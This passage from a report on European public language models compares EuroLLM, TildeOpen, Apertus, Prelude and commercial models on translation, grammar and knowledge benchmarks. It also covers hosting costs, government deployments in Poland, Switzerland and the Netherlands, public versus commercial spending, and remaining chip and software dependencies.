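Finally, researchers test base and instruction-tuned models differently. Bergmanis and colleagues gave base models five solved examples before each question. *EuroLLM-22B* used three other models to judge the free-form answers of instruction-tuned models. EuroLLM's 22-billion-parameter model scored 59.3% on translated general-knowledge questions in the first study and 65.6% in the second. The studies also used different translations, languages and versions of the model, so the higher score does not by itself show that the model improved.

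### Translation

The table gives results from the EuroLLM team's comparison of instruction-tuned models. Each score is an average over the official EU languages that the test covers. The translation column shows COMET scores on FLORES, and the others show the percentage of correct answers.

| Model | Parameters (billion) | Translation | General knowledge | Harder knowledge | School mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
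| EuroLLM-22B | 23 | 88.9 | 65.6 | 46.8 | 77.8 |
| EuroLLM-9B | 9 | 88.9 | 61.5 | 39.0 | 71.0 |
| Apertus-70B | 70 | 85.1 | 61.7 | 37.8 | 73.6 |
| Apertus-8B | 8 | 87.8 | 54.0 | 30.4 | 61.4 |
| OLMo-3.1-32B | 32 | 80.1 | 68.2 | 58.9 | 88.8 |
| Mistral-3.2-24B | 24 | 86.7 | 76.0 | 65.6 | 90.8 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 27 | 88.8 | 75.8 | 61.6 | 89.9 |
| Qwen-3-32B | 32 | 86.0 | 79.9 | 71.3 | 92.0 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 70 | 88.0 | 79.9 | 68.0 | 93.0 |

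EuroLLM-9B translates as well as Gemma-3-27B, which is three times its size, and slightly better than Llama-3.3-70B. On WMT25, a test with longer texts, Gemma-3-27B scores 83.9 and EuroLLM-22B scores 80.9. Apertus-70B translates worse than the smaller Apertus-8B on FLORES but better on WMT25. The larger model probably failed to follow some of the FLORES instructions, since it is unlikely to be worse at the languages themselves.

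TildeOpen translates slightly better than EuroLLM. Bergmanis and colleagues tuned both models for translation on the same 2 million documents and tested them on translations from six languages into as many as 24, including Latvian and Estonian. The average COMET scores, on a scale from 0 to 1, were 0.834 for TildeOpen and 0.825 for EuroLLM. GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from 2025 included for reference, scored 0.842.

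The researchers tuned both models on the same data, which makes this comparison fairer than most. They also checked that their version of EuroLLM scored within 0.003 of the version its developers tuned. GPT-4.1 led TildeOpen by 0.022 in translations from English but by only 0.005 in translations from Lithuanian. By this measure, a Lithuanian office translating its own documents would have gained little from GPT-4.1.

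### Grammar and writing

Bergmanis and colleagues also tested four base models of 22 to 40 billion parameters on grammar, reading and knowledge, with these results in per cent:

| Test | TildeOpen | EuroLLM-22B (preview) | ALIA-40b | Gemma 2 27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammar (MultiBLiMP) | 99.0 | 96.4 | 96.7 | 95.7 |
| Reading (Belebele) | 84.7 | 82.5 | 76.8 | 79.5 |
| Science (translated) | 65.3 | 65.6 | 65.9 | 72.4 |
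| General knowledge (translated) | 59.9 | 59.3 | 60.7 | 69.3 |
| National exams (original) | 66.6 | 62.5 | 62.7 | 71.2 |

In the grammar test, TildeOpen chose the wrong sentence in 1.0% of pairs, compared with 3.6% for EuroLLM and 4.3% for Gemma 2. TildeOpen had the best score in 20 of the 23 languages tested.

The editors' counts of mistakes in free writing show the same pattern. In Latvian, the rates described earlier work out to at most 26 mistakes in TildeOpen's 2,652 words, about 63 in EuroLLM's 2,116 and nearly 400 in Gemma 2's 3,957. In Estonian, TildeOpen's error rate was less than a third of Gemma 2's. These differences are too large to be chance, but only two editors worked on each language. They counted style problems and phrases borrowed from English as well as grammatical errors, and other editors might count differently.

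The count covers no other languages. TildeOpen's developers gave Irish and Maltese only baseline support in the tokeniser, so its success in Latvian is weak evidence of how well it handles either language. All three models were base models, so the editors did not judge how well they respond to requests.

The overall ranking of TildeOpen and Gemma 2 depends on how many tests of each kind it includes. The researchers gave three points for first place on a test, two for second and one for third. Gemma 2 averaged 2.0 points and TildeOpen 1.8, because three of the five tests measure knowledge. If grammar and reading together had counted for half the total and the three knowledge tests for the other half, TildeOpen would have won by 2.0 to 1.75.

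### Knowledge and reasoning

Public models are clearly weak in knowledge and reasoning. Mistral-3.2-24B is almost the same size as EuroLLM-22B, but it scored about 10 points higher on general knowledge in the EU's official languages and 19 points higher on a harder knowledge test. However, EuroLLM-22B beat Apertus-70B, which is three times its size, by four points on both general knowledge and mathematics.

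Gemma 2 still outscored all three European models on untranslated national exams, so foreign subject matter explains little of the gap.

The mathematics column does not measure performance in small languages, because the test covers ten languages, of which only German, French and Spanish are official in the EU. The comparison also favours EuroLLM in one respect. Its developers ran every model in non-reasoning mode, so models such as Qwen 3 could not work through a problem at length before answering, as they normally can. The developers had removed such reasoning from EuroLLM's own instruction examples.

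The comparison is already ageing, too. It leaves out Apertus 1.5 and Alibaba's Qwen 3.5, which are both newer.

### Prelude 9B

Prelude is a base model, so its results should be compared with those of other base models. OpenEuroLLM reports that it consistently ranks among the strongest of the open models it was compared with on multilingual tests, including Belebele, Global MMLU, INCLUDE and MultiBLiMP. The consortium also calls Prelude "broadly competitive" with fully open models of similar size on English tests, after removing test items that overlapped with the training data.

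The consortium tested German, Norwegian and Finnish in more depth. In OpenEuroLLM's German tests, Prelude averages higher than the newest 9-billion-parameter EuroLLM, Apertus 8B, Olmo 3 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. Qwen3.5 9B averages clearly higher than Prelude, though Prelude matches or beats it on a few tests, such as one on conversational question answering. The two average about the same in the multilingual comparison. OpenEuroLLM says it did not specifically check the German tests for overlap with the training data, so Prelude's German lead over other open models is less certain than the English results.

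Norwegian and Finnish have far more text than Irish or Maltese, and German has even more. None of the three detailed evaluations covers a language with under a billion tokens on the web. OpenEuroLLM itself says that Prelude performs best in high-resource languages and warns against mistaking fluency for accuracy. GeekRadar's *Prelude 9B opens a European AI model’s training record* (2026) makes a similar point about office work. A team processing Norwegian admissions forms would have to check that the model can get a deadline, an exception and two similar institution names right in one answer.

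### Current commercial models

The leading commercial models in December 2026 are Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4. The most recent comparisons for small languages tested these models' predecessors.

The most detailed evidence is for Irish. In June, Údarás na Gaeltachta, the state agency for Ireland's Irish-speaking districts, launched a public leaderboard with University College Cork, the University of Limerick and independent researchers (Údarás na Gaeltachta, 2026). According to University College Cork, the leaderboard uses five Irish tests, including IRLBench. By the end of the month, Gemini models held the top three places, led by Gemini 3 Flash. Claude Opus 4.8 and the Chinese open-weight model GLM 5.2 were also in the top five, and GPT-5 had dropped from second to sixth (Údarás na Gaeltachta, *Irish-language AI leaderboard adds four new models, including Claude Opus 4.8*,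 2026). Fable 5 was missing, presumably because of the American export order that month.

GLM 5.2's result matters for public offices because they can run the model on their own machines. In Irish, it did better than a leading American commercial model from 2025. The agency's two announcements do not mention EuroLLM, Apertus or TildeOpen.

Gemini 3 Flash is smaller than Gemini 3 Pro but did better in Irish. The agency suggests that enlarging a model may improve its English but make it worse in languages such as Irish. That is possible, but Google does not publish the models' sizes or training data, and the two may differ in many other ways. The leaderboard better supports the agency's warning that a newer version is not always an improvement, since Claude 3.7 appeared to do worse than Claude 3.5 on many Irish tasks.

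The agency also describes AI models as performing at levels comparable to humans on Irish-language tasks. The grammar test reported by RTÉ gives some reason to doubt this, since its designers called the results "not great", although they may have tested older models. A model can answer an exam question correctly in Irish while still making grammatical mistakes, such as using the wrong genitive.

Ireland also has its own open models. *Qomhrá* (McInerney, Tran and colleagues, 2025) describes a bilingual model that improved on UCCIX, an earlier open Irish model, by up to 29% in Irish. The researchers used Gemini 2.5 Pro to translate the instruction examples into Irish, so Qomhrá learned part of its Irish from a commercial model. The improvement over UCCIX does not show how close Qomhrá comes to Gemini.

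*Icelandic Math Eval*, by Einarsson, Haraldsson and colleagues, collects 1,027 problems from Icelandic mathematics competitions held between 1984 and 2025. It tests three commercial models with and without multiple-choice options, but no European public model.

The table lists the most recent commercial models in each comparison and any European models tested with them.

| Language | Comparison | Commercial models | European public models |
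|---|---|---|---|
| Irish | Údarás na Gaeltachta, June 2026 | Gemini 3 Flash and Pro, Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5 | None named |
| Irish, Latvian, Maltese | Dialogue games by Hakimov and colleagues, August 2026 | GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.8 | None |
| Latvian | Translation test by Bergmanis and colleagues | GPT-4.1 | TildeOpen, EuroLLM |
| Icelandic | Mathematics test by Einarsson and colleagues | Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5 | None |
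| Basque | Tests and user votes by Sainz and colleagues, 2025 | GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Latxa 70B, adapted from Llama |

No row in the table compares a European public model with a commercial model from 2026. The Latvian row has the two best-placed European models, but its commercial model is old and its scores are averages over many languages. The commercial models in the Basque row date from 2024.

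Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 are probably well ahead of every European public model on knowledge and reasoning in all five languages. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.8 already beat every open-weight model in the August dialogue games, and EuroLLM trails open-weight models of its own size. In Latvian writing, the gap may be small or even favour TildeOpen, because a rival can improve only slightly on a model that makes fewer than one mistake per 100 words. Comparing them would require only a few Latvian editors, a few thousand words from each model and an instruction-tuned version of TildeOpen.

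The Institute of the Estonian Language (EKI) publishes a national leaderboard that shows each model's score on each test and labels the open models. EKI warns users not to treat an empty cell as a zero, since it means only that nobody ran that test on the model. Leaving missing results out of the average can also mislead, because a model run only on the easier tests will have a higher average.

### Size, data and later training

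The EuroLLM team tuned its 9-billion- and 22-billion-parameter models on a new set of instruction examples and compared them with the earlier versions. The old and new versions started from similar base models, so most of the difference comes from the instruction tuning. The table shows the changes in score, again averaged over official EU languages.

| Change | General knowledge | Harder knowledge | School mathematics | Translation |
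|---|---|---|---|---|
| From 9 to 22 billion parameters, both with the new tuning | +4.1 | +7.8 | +6.8 | 0.0 |
| New tuning, 9 billion parameters | +6.5 | +8.9 | +9.1 | +0.1 |
| New tuning, 22 billion parameters | +4.4 | +7.5 | +3.9 | 0.0 |

On the knowledge tests, better instruction tuning raised scores about as much as using two and a half times as many parameters. The new 9-billion-parameter model scored 61.5 on general knowledge, and the old 22-billion-parameter model scored 61.2. Neither better tuning nor more parameters affected translation. The new tuning made both models worse at choosing the most plausible ending for a short passage.

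Instruction tuning can even reverse a ranking. Apertus-70B scored higher than EuroLLM-22B when the developers compared the base models, but lower on most tests after instruction tuning. A government that chose between the two on base scores alone might have picked the less useful assistant.

Public models trail commercial open-weight ones mainly for reasons other than size. Qwen-3-30B-A3B uses only about 3 billion parameters for each token, yet it scores 80.6 on general knowledge, 15 points more than EuroLLM-22B. Large companies can also train a small model to imitate a much larger one of their own, a method called distillation. Aksenova and colleagues point out that Google relied heavily on distillation for the one-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3. Bergmanis and colleagues reasonably left distilled models out of their comparison so that they could judge their own training methods, but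 a ministry can download those models too.

The mix of languages in the training data affects language skills most. OLMo-3.1-32B, a fully open American model trained mainly on English, beats EuroLLM-22B on general knowledge by 68.2 to 65.6 and on school mathematics by 88.8 to 77.8, but trails far behind in translation, at 80.1 to 88.9. Gemma 2 similarly outperformed TildeOpen on knowledge but made over ten times as many mistakes in Latvian. These comparisons cannot separate the effect of the language mix from that of the amount and quality of the text, but they fit the earlier evidence that general skills transfer between languages more easily than grammar and local knowledge.

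Public projects can therefore probably gain the most, at the lowest cost, from better instruction tuning. *Qwen3.5-9B-EU-SFT*, published on the model-sharing site Hugging Face by the user birgermoell, describes a first attempt within OpenEuroLLM to tune Alibaba's Qwen3.5 9B on European instruction examples. The model's accuracy on a set of European tasks rose from 59.3% to 68.1%. Birgermoell also published the test set, so the gain may be smaller on tasks that other people wrote.

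These results do not show how much Irish or Maltese would gain from better tuning, because most of EuroLLM's instruction examples are in English and an average over many languages can rise while scores in the smallest languages stay the same. Prelude's published checkpoints offer one way to study the earlier stages of training. Researchers can give several saved versions of the model the same Maltese sentences and see when its grammar stopped improving during pre-training.

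## Running the models and getting them used

Anyone can download Apertus or TildeOpen, but the download contains only the model's parameters. Before a town hall can use the model to answer letters, someone has to tune it to follow requests, run it on GPUs day and night, connect it to the town's documents and handle complaints about its mistakes. A EuroHPC award can cover the tuning, but the rest needs other funding, usually after the allocation has ended.

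### After the allocation ends

Supercomputers are poorly suited to running chatbots. Jobs on them wait in a queue and are stopped after about a day, but a chatbot needs a few GPUs permanently, even at night, when few people use it and other research projects could use the idle GPUs. People also expect a chatbot to keep working when the centre shuts down the machine for maintenance.

CSCS, the Swiss centre that runs Alps, has made a limited exception. In July 2026 it started an inference service, which runs finished models on request, for its own users and, through them, Swiss universities, according to the Apertus 1.5 announcement (Rietz-Pankoke, Russo and Anchisi, 2026). A canton or a newspaper still has to find another host. CSCS processes everything in Switzerland and does not record prompts or responses.

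A model also needs upkeep. Apertus co-leader Martin Jaggi told ti8m, a Swiss IT company, that Apertus's data went up to spring 2024 and that the team planned two new versions a year. Safety work is also ongoing, and an office that wants to use a base model such as Prelude has to do that work itself or wait for a tuned version.

About 25 people work on GPT-NL, the Dutch model, according to TNO's *De ontwikkeling van GPT-NL* (2026). At the €100,000 salary assumed earlier, a full-time team of that size would cost €2.5 million a year and use up the €13.5 million starting grant in under five and a half years, even with no spending on computing. The grant's conditions require the project to recover its running costs from users, according to Computer Weekly's *Netherlands moves GPT-NL from lab to live* (2026). Lokke Moerel, a law professor who advised the project, complains that Dutch projects find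 starting capital much more easily than money for the next step.

### What hosting costs

Suppose a public service receives 100,000 messages a day, a tenth of them in the busiest hour. For each message the model reads 2,000 tokens (the question, the conversation so far and passages from official web pages) and writes 400. The service rents B200 GPUs at the $2.90 an hour used earlier. Apart from the price, these are all assumptions.

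To write one token, a GPU has to read every parameter from its memory. A B200 can read about 8,000 gigabytes a second, and each parameter takes up two bytes. The GPU can write a token for many users in the same pass, here 32, and is assumed to reach half its top speed:

tokens written per second = 32 × 0.5 × 8,000 ÷ (2 × billions of parameters)

Reading the incoming text depends on arithmetic speed instead. Each token takes two operations per parameter, and the table's figures are calculated assuming the chip runs at 40% of its peak speed.

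| | 9 billion parameters | 30 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Memory for the parameters | 18 GB | 60 GB |
| Tokens one GPU can write per second | 7,100 | 2,100 |
| Share of one GPU needed in the busiest hour | 27% | 89% |
| GPUs rented, including one spare | 2 | 3 |
| Rent per year | $51,000 | $76,000 |
| Rent per message | 0.14 cents | 0.21 cents |

The larger model needs a second working GPU because queues grow quickly when a machine is near capacity. *Scaling sovereign inference for national AI initiatives*, the hosting company CUDO Compute's account of its own work, describes a real service on hardware of a similar scale, where one server with eight GPUs ran the 70-billion-parameter Apertus for over 20,000 users, with 1,000 sessions open at once.

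Longer answers change the result most. If the 30-billion-parameter model wrote 4,000 tokens of reasoning before each reply, the service would need about eight GPUs, costing $203,000 a year. A good tokeniser reduces the computing needed, because the model takes fewer steps to write the same reply. LUMI reports that TildeOpen's tokeniser is 41% more efficient in Latvian than Llama 3's and 24% more efficient than GPT-4o's.

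Small services pay far more per message to run their own model. At 5,000 messages a day, either model would still need one rented GPU and a spare, and each message would cost almost 3 cents. One commercial host sells access to the 70-billion-parameter Apertus 1.5 at €0.70 per million tokens read and €2.80 per million written, or about a quarter of a cent for the same message. A small town with that traffic would pay the host about €4,600 a year for a larger model. Running its own makes sense mainly if it cannot send its documents to an outside company.

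Staff cost more than the GPUs in all these cases. Employing four people to keep the service running, update its sources, test its answers and help users would cost €400,000 a year, at least five times the GPU rent in the table for the larger model.

### Poland's government assistant

The best-documented public service that uses one of these models is Polish. Deputy minister Standerski (2026) told parliament that on 31 December 2025 the digital ministry added an assistant built on PLLuM to mObywatel, the government app in which Poles keep digital copies of their identity documents. The assistant answers questions about public services using only official documents, and can link to the right service in the app. According to the OECD's *Virtual assistant in mObywatel* (2026), the ministry's team runs the model itself, strips personal details from messages and does not link conversations to users.

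People used the assistant 600,000 times in its first two months. *KPRM i Senat wkraczają w świat algorytmów* (Tokarz, 2026) reports that by 24 August it had handled 1.17 million messages in 730,000 conversations, mostly about identity cards, passports and vehicle registration. These figures suggest that use fell sharply after the launch. The daily average dropped from about 10,000 to 3,200 if the first figure counts messages, or to about 700 if it counts conversations. The comparison fails only if the first figure also includes people who opened the assistant and wrote nothing.

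The app had 13.5 million users in October, according to Geekweek's *mObywatel ma już 13,5 mln użytkowników. Będą kolejne nowości*, so at most about one in 18 had talked to the assistant by late August. By contrast, Kulig (2026) reports in *Ponad 5,5 mln użyć w mObywatelu. Jedna usługa całkowicie zdominowała wakacje* that users opened the app's page for checking their driving penalty points over 5.5 million times during the summer holidays.

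Of the users who rated whole conversations with the assistant, 44% called them good or very good and 44% called them bad or very bad. Votes on single answers were better, with 62% positive. The bad ratings probably reflect the assistant's limited sources as well as the model. Government instructions were sometimes outdated and rarely in a consistent format, so the team restricted the assistant to sources that the digital ministry controls. Someone who asks about another ministry's service may get no useful answer, even if the model's Polish is good.

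Government offices also use PLLuM. Gdynia uses it to search its public information bulletin, Łódź to analyse internal documents, and the resort town of Międzyzdroje to extract data from documents. In August, the prime minister's office, the Senate and the state's legal office began testing an assistant for officials. Rzeczpospolita's *Prawny asystent AI dla polskich urzędników. „Musi być już precyzyjny* (2026) describes how testers enter a legal problem, receive two or three versions of the answer and pick the one closest to the law. The tool for removing personal details at first blacked out every date, including the document's own. The official who signs a document remains responsible for it.

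### Apertus: hosting by companies and volunteers

The Swiss team arranged hosting for Apertus before releasing it in September 2025. Swisscom (2025) made the model available on its Swiss AI platform at launch. For everyone else, the team turned to Public AI, a non-profit that offers free access through a website.

Public AI counted more than 15,000 users, 300 developers and 40 volunteers in the first week. Its partners included the supercomputing centres in Switzerland and Jülich, so public machines provided some of the hosting. Staff from Amazon's cloud business in Zurich also helped to work out how many clusters the service needed, according to *Behind the scenes* (Jourdan, 2026). The model was meant to reduce dependence on American companies, but it reached the public partly with help from one. This dependence is limited because the volunteers can move the same files to another host.

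The funding is less secure than the technology. Public AI's *About the Inference Utility* explains that donated GPU time and advertising subsidies support free access, and that the group hopes states will eventually contribute. The service shrinks if a donor needs its GPUs back.

The canton of Ticino has a more permanent arrangement. The local company Artificialy tuned the 8-billion-parameter Apertus for translation, and the canton runs it on GPUs in its own data centre. Cantonal staff translate between Italian, German, French, Romanian, Ukrainian and other languages, and many of the documents are confidential. They may use online translators such as DeepL, but must remove personal details by hand where data protection rules require it. About 100 employees were to test the model first, according to EPFL's *Apertus powers in-house AI translation for Ticino*.

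In Artificialy's own tests, Apertus 8B scored 90% before tuning and 94% afterwards, while an untuned version of Meta's Llama Scout scored 91.4%. The comparison therefore shows the value of tuning more than the value of Apertus. The canton also chose Apertus because its training data are public, unlike those of the French model in Artificialy's earlier tool.

Other users include the Basel news site Bajour, which runs Apertus on its own equipment to search years of cantonal parliament transcripts. The Federal Supreme Court and the city of Zurich have run pilots. The Zurich agency Liip tested Apertus in its tool for answering residents' questions but had not used it for clients, because too many answers went beyond what the sources supported, according to Swissinfo's *Has Swiss AI model Apertus lived up to the hype?*. Version 1.5 improved on this, but not enough for Liip to settle on a use.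 One wrong answer about Zurich's population was partly due to the search software, which had picked an old source.

### Why downloads are weak evidence

After a year, Apertus had 4 million downloads, but its community lead, Oleg Lavrovsky, knew of only about 70 outside deployments and more than 100 models that others had derived from it. TildeOpen's Hugging Face page showed 2,126 downloads in a month.

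The site counts requests for a model's files. A server that fetches the model at every restart, or a program that automatically tests new software, can add hundreds of downloads even if nobody uses the model. Conversely, a ministry may download a model once and serve 10,000 officials from that copy. Developers often can't supply the missing figures, because open licences don't require anyone to report what they do with a model. For the same reason, nobody knows the full extent of PLLuM's use. Lavrovsky's count of 70 is therefore a minimum, and it doesn't distinguish a student's experiment from a cantonal office's use.

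Counts of messages, returning users and paid contracts would be better evidence. Poland publishes some message counts, and GPT-NL's customers provide an early example of paid contracts.

### GPT-NL's first customers

GPT-NL began testing five uses in February 2026. In each, a TNO team installs the model on the customer's own machines and works with the customer for three to six months. Customers pay for the staff time and the licence.

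| Test | GPT-NL's task | Compared with |
|---|---|---|
| Gem, a chatbot for nearly 30 municipalities | Answering residents' questions | Models already in use |
| HIP, a writing assistant for officials | Drafting and checking letters in plain Dutch | The best model in HIP so far |
| Assistant for the government's website | Answering questions about public services | The current commercial model |
| Netherlands Forensic Institute | Classifying evidence, after tuning on forensic data | The institute's current models |
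| TNO | Work on classified and private documents | Not yet decided |

The interior ministry pays for the first three, and the other two customers helped to build the model, so none of the five is evidence of demand on the open market. The tests are still valuable because most compare a public model with one already in daily use, which published benchmarks rarely do. Gem handled nearly 70,000 conversations in 2024, and HSD Foundation (2026) reports that 27 municipalities are taking part in its test.

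The project planned to have ten customers by the spring. In late June, CENL's *KB Becomes Launching Partner of GPT-NL* (2026) named four partners, including the Dutch national library, which had just joined. The library is testing whether the model can help readers search newspapers, books and magazines more than 140 years old. At the time, it expected the public version at the end of the year. In November, TNO described a newsroom test with a commercial customer, the publisher DPG Media.

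### Who benefits, and what most people use

Ticino, the Polish ministries and the Dutch forensic institute, all documented users, hold documents that they cannot easily send to a foreign service. The other documented users, Artificialy and Tilde, sell translation, which is what European public models do best. TildeOpen cannot yet follow instructions, and Tilde planned to build a specialised translation model on it next, so most of its eventual users may not know they are using it.

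Openness benefits researchers who need published training data more than the highest benchmark scores. AI Singapore chose Apertus for one version of SEA-LION because it could find out exactly which data the Swiss team had used. EPFL researchers used Apertus as a basis for open medical models, for which hidden training data would be a serious drawback.

The evidence on whether ordinary speakers use these models is indirect. In *EuroLLM*, the Dutch consultant Hoeijmakers (2026) wrote in November 2026 that most people encounter AI through assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. He had largely overlooked the EuroLLM model himself, although he advises organisations on AI. Even TNO, which leads GPT-NL, uses Microsoft's assistant by default under its rule "Copilot, unless". Its staff are to use GPT-NL when the material is too sensitive for Copilot.

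Commercial assistants also work well enough in many languages that users have little reason to switch. *Les chatbots parlent-ils vraiment néerlandais ?* (Ledoux-Beaugrand, 2026) finds that ChatGPT and its rivals handle Dutch well but sometimes miss its cultural context. A person who wants help with a job application will probably accept those lapses.

None of this measures how speakers of Irish, Maltese or Latvian use AI assistants. Most of the documented deployments serve people who write Polish, Dutch, Italian or German, all languages with plenty of text. Speakers of smaller languages may use ChatGPT in their own language, use it in English, or avoid it. National statistics offices already ask people how they use the internet, and could add a question about which assistant they use and in which language.

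## Public and commercial development compared

Public projects and commercial laboratories train models on the same kinds of chips, often with the same software and much of the same web text. They differ most in how much money they have and whom they answer to.

### Spending and what it buys

The EU and its member states spend about €1.4 billion a year on EuroHPC's machines and AI Factories. Commercial spending is far larger. Abhishek Upperwal, whose company Soket AI is building a model for India, spoke of American investment of "$100 or $300 or $500bn" in The Guardian's *Governments Are Spending Billions on Their Own 'Sovereign' AI Technologies* (2025). *Buy versus Build an LLM* (Lu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate by the investment firm Menlo Ventures that companies spent $37 billion on generative AI in 2025, three times as much as the year before. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google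 together had 88% of the market for direct access to models.

Public spending on language varies widely. *Large language models as attributes of statehood* (Kayser-Bril, 2026) reports that Slovakia pays about €30,000 a year for its national text collection, while Spain set aside €1 billion over five years for a plan to promote its languages.

| Project or programme | Amount | Average per year |
|---|---|---|
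| European frontier project, estimate by Schnitzer and colleagues | €800 billion in the first three years | €267 billion |
| EuroHPC machines and AI Factories | €10 billion in seven years | €1.4 billion |
| Spain's plan for its languages | €1 billion in five years | €200 million |
| OpenEuroLLM | €37.4 million in three years | €12.5 million |
| Slovak text collection | Continuing since 2002 | €30,000 |

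A frontier project is estimated to cost about 190 times what EuroHPC spends in a year, so Europe's public machines cannot match the number of experiments the leading companies run or serve hundreds of millions of users. But the ratio is a poor guide to whether Europe can afford a modest multilingual model, because a single training run costs far less than a frontier project.

Apertus-70B and Meta's Llama 3.3 70B have the same number of parameters. Lu and colleagues, who include builders of Apertus and SEA-LION, report that the main training run took about 6 million GPU hours for Apertus and 7 million for Llama. Yet Llama scored 18 points higher on general knowledge in the EU's official languages, so the size of the main run explains little of the gap. Meta's advantage probably came from its work before and after that run, such as choosing training text, testing designs and tuning the model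 on instructions.

Those extra steps also need computing. Lu and colleagues cite an estimate by the research organisation Epoch AI that developing a model takes 1.2 to 4 times as much computing in total as the final run. For Prelude, that total would be worth $590,000 to $2 million at the rental value used earlier. OpenEuroLLM's award for trials on LUMI was one and a half times the computing for the main run, which fits that range. Even $2 million is only about 5% of the consortium's budget.

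Lu and colleagues suggest a much higher reference figure for governments that want to build from scratch, the market value of companies that have already built a comparable model. For the best-known companies, this is in the billions. It may be a fair guide to the price of assembling a competitive team, but it overstates the funding a public model for Latvian needs because it includes the income that investors expect from customers.

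A large budget helps less with a shortage of text. The web holds about a billion tokens of Maltese for either Google or OpenEuroLLM to collect. Developers can pay people to produce more, and SEA-LION's team interviewed people in the field about subjects such as rural farming and migrant workers' lives because there was too little about them online.

### Speed, staff and the choice of languages

According to Lu and colleagues, big commercial providers replace or retire model versions within months to about a year. OpenEuroLLM needed about 22 months to release its first official model. If companies replace their models every six months, three generations pass in that time. The Swiss team took only ten months to get from Apertus to version 1.5, partly because it already had its machine and a first model to build on.

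Fast replacement of models can be a problem for a public office. Officials have to test each new version, and a company can withdraw the old one even if it worked well. An office that has downloaded Apertus can keep the same version for ten years, though the model's answers will become outdated.

Pay is a harder problem. Lu and colleagues compare the most sought-after engineers' pay to professional athletes' and warn that losing one lead architect can delay a frontier project by months or years. EuroHPC awards don't help because a project cannot turn GPU hours into salaries. An engineer who halved the computing needed for OpenEuroLLM's 32-billion-parameter model would save about $860,000 worth of GPU hours on Leonardo, but the consortium could not use any of that to pay the engineer.

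Public projects choose their languages openly, so a Maltese minister can ask why EuroLLM's Maltese is poor. Commercial developers rarely explain how they weigh small languages, and their choices can change from one version to the next. In 2025, Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote better Icelandic than the newer Claude 4 models. Outsiders could measure the decline but lacked the training data needed to find its cause.

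### Audits and failures

In *EU Artificial intelligence ambition* (2024), the European Court of Auditors judged the EU's AI investment targets too vague, found that the Commission had not updated them, and concluded that the Commission's coordination with member states had limited effects. The main target was €20 billion a year of public and private investment over a decade, of which the Commission planned to supply €1 billion a year from 2021 to 2027.

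The auditors also approved EuroHPC's accounts, but its private members had contributed only €18.4 million in kind out of a promised €420 million, or 4%, according to Science Business' *Joint undertakings have mixed success in securing private resources* (2024). A year later, ERA Portal Austria (2025) reported that the auditors still saw huge difficulties in meeting the private contribution target by the end of 2027. EuroHPC is therefore closer to a purely public programme than its founders intended.

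These audits concern money and coordination, and they reveal little about the quality of the resulting models. The European Court of Auditors' *2026+ Work Programme* schedules a report on AI and supercomputing for 2027, which will examine whether EU-funded investment helps the European AI industry grow. A project could contribute to that growth even if its model wrote unusable Irish, so a separate evaluation will be needed to show how well these models handle small languages.

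Commercial developers answer to customers, who can leave, and to investors, who can withdraw funding. This works well for large groups of customers, but speakers of Irish or Maltese are too few to have much influence by leaving.

Public and commercial projects also fail differently. When a commercial laboratory shuts down, its investors bear most of the loss, and a closed model usually disappears with the service. When a public project fails, taxpayers bear the loss but can keep the text, code and weights it published. A public failure may also be harder to notice, because the team can deliver everything in its contract even if nobody uses the model. Failures are easier to see in applications, such as the legal chatbot that New York City shut down for unreliable advice after it had cost over $600,000. Lu and colleagues suggest that a reliable commercial model restricted to searching approved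 documents may be safer in such cases.

### Four choices for public projects

With a fixed amount of computing, a team can treat many languages equally or concentrate on stronger reasoning. TildeOpen leans towards equal treatment, while Prelude, trained mostly on English, code and mathematics, leans towards reasoning. Lu and colleagues advise governments to avoid uses that a few commercial providers already dominate, such as programming, and to look for unmet public needs. By that advice, public money is better spent on equal treatment of languages, because a model that writes clean Latvian is harder to replace than a mediocre reasoning model. However, a model that writes perfect Latvian but cannot reason will misapply benefits rules, so most offices would need both abilities, though not necessarily from the same model.

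Teams also choose between using only lawful, well-documented text and using more text. Poland's PLLuM team left most of its Polish text out of the commercial versions. Lawful text is also getting more expensive to buy. Singapore's developers found that owners expected higher prices after prominent copyright lawsuits.

*The Icelandic Approach* (2024), from Iceland's Ministry of Culture and Business Affairs, describes a compromise. Authors contribute book manuscripts, and the compilers cut them into fragments of about 500 words, shuffle the fragments and leave out the author's name. A model can learn literary Icelandic from these fragments but cannot reproduce a novel or imitate a named writer. Because no chapter is left intact, the model probably learns less about telling a long story. The compromise still seems worthwhile for a language with few digital books.

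The EU can divide its computing time among many teams or use it for one large run. EUROPA's prize is at most about 8.2 million H100 hours. That would cover about 21 runs like Prelude's, or over 100 adaptations of a 70-billion-parameter model. Engineers learn things about scale from a large run that they cannot learn from small ones, but one bad design decision can ruin the whole run.

*Airbus for AI* (Tan, Jackson and colleagues, 2025) goes further and proposes pooling the programmes of several middle-sized powers, including Canada, Germany, Japan, Spain and Sweden, in one public company. The Guardian's list of these countries does not include Latvia, Ireland or Malta, and a company with such large members would have little reason to put Maltese first.

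Governments can insist on public licences or support a firm that can sustain a product. According to 葉, Uljan Sharka, whose company leads EUROPA, sees a lack of investment and European companies' reluctance to use local systems as obstacles to a European AI industry. An open licence solves neither problem, but it protects users if somebody buys the firm. Tilde combines the two aims by publishing its model and selling translation services.

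### Dependencies that remain

Training a model in Europe removes some foreign dependencies but leaves others, most obviously the reliance on foreign chips. Stan (2026), in *Europe opens bidding for seven AI ‘gigafactories’*, points out that even the planned Gigafactories will run on American chips. The investor Nathan Benaich (2025), in *‘Sovereign AI’ is political branding*, argues that the harder countries push for independence, the more dependent they become. He gives the example of a $20 billion project in the United Arab Emirates that relies entirely on American chips, software and infrastructure.

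His argument applies better to new machines than to finished models. If the United States banned chip exports, JUPITER would keep running and Europe would still have EuroLLM's weights. But Europe could no longer expand its computing capacity, and after several years it could no longer train models at all.

The EuroLLM team trained its models with Megatron-LM, open-source software from NVIDIA, and has published its own modified copy, so NVIDIA cannot take it away. Using a company's model design creates even less dependence on that company. Prelude has the same number of layers and the same width as Alibaba's Qwen3 8B, but Alibaba has published that design and anyone can follow it. Lu and colleagues advise governments to copy proven designs and leave risky innovations to others.

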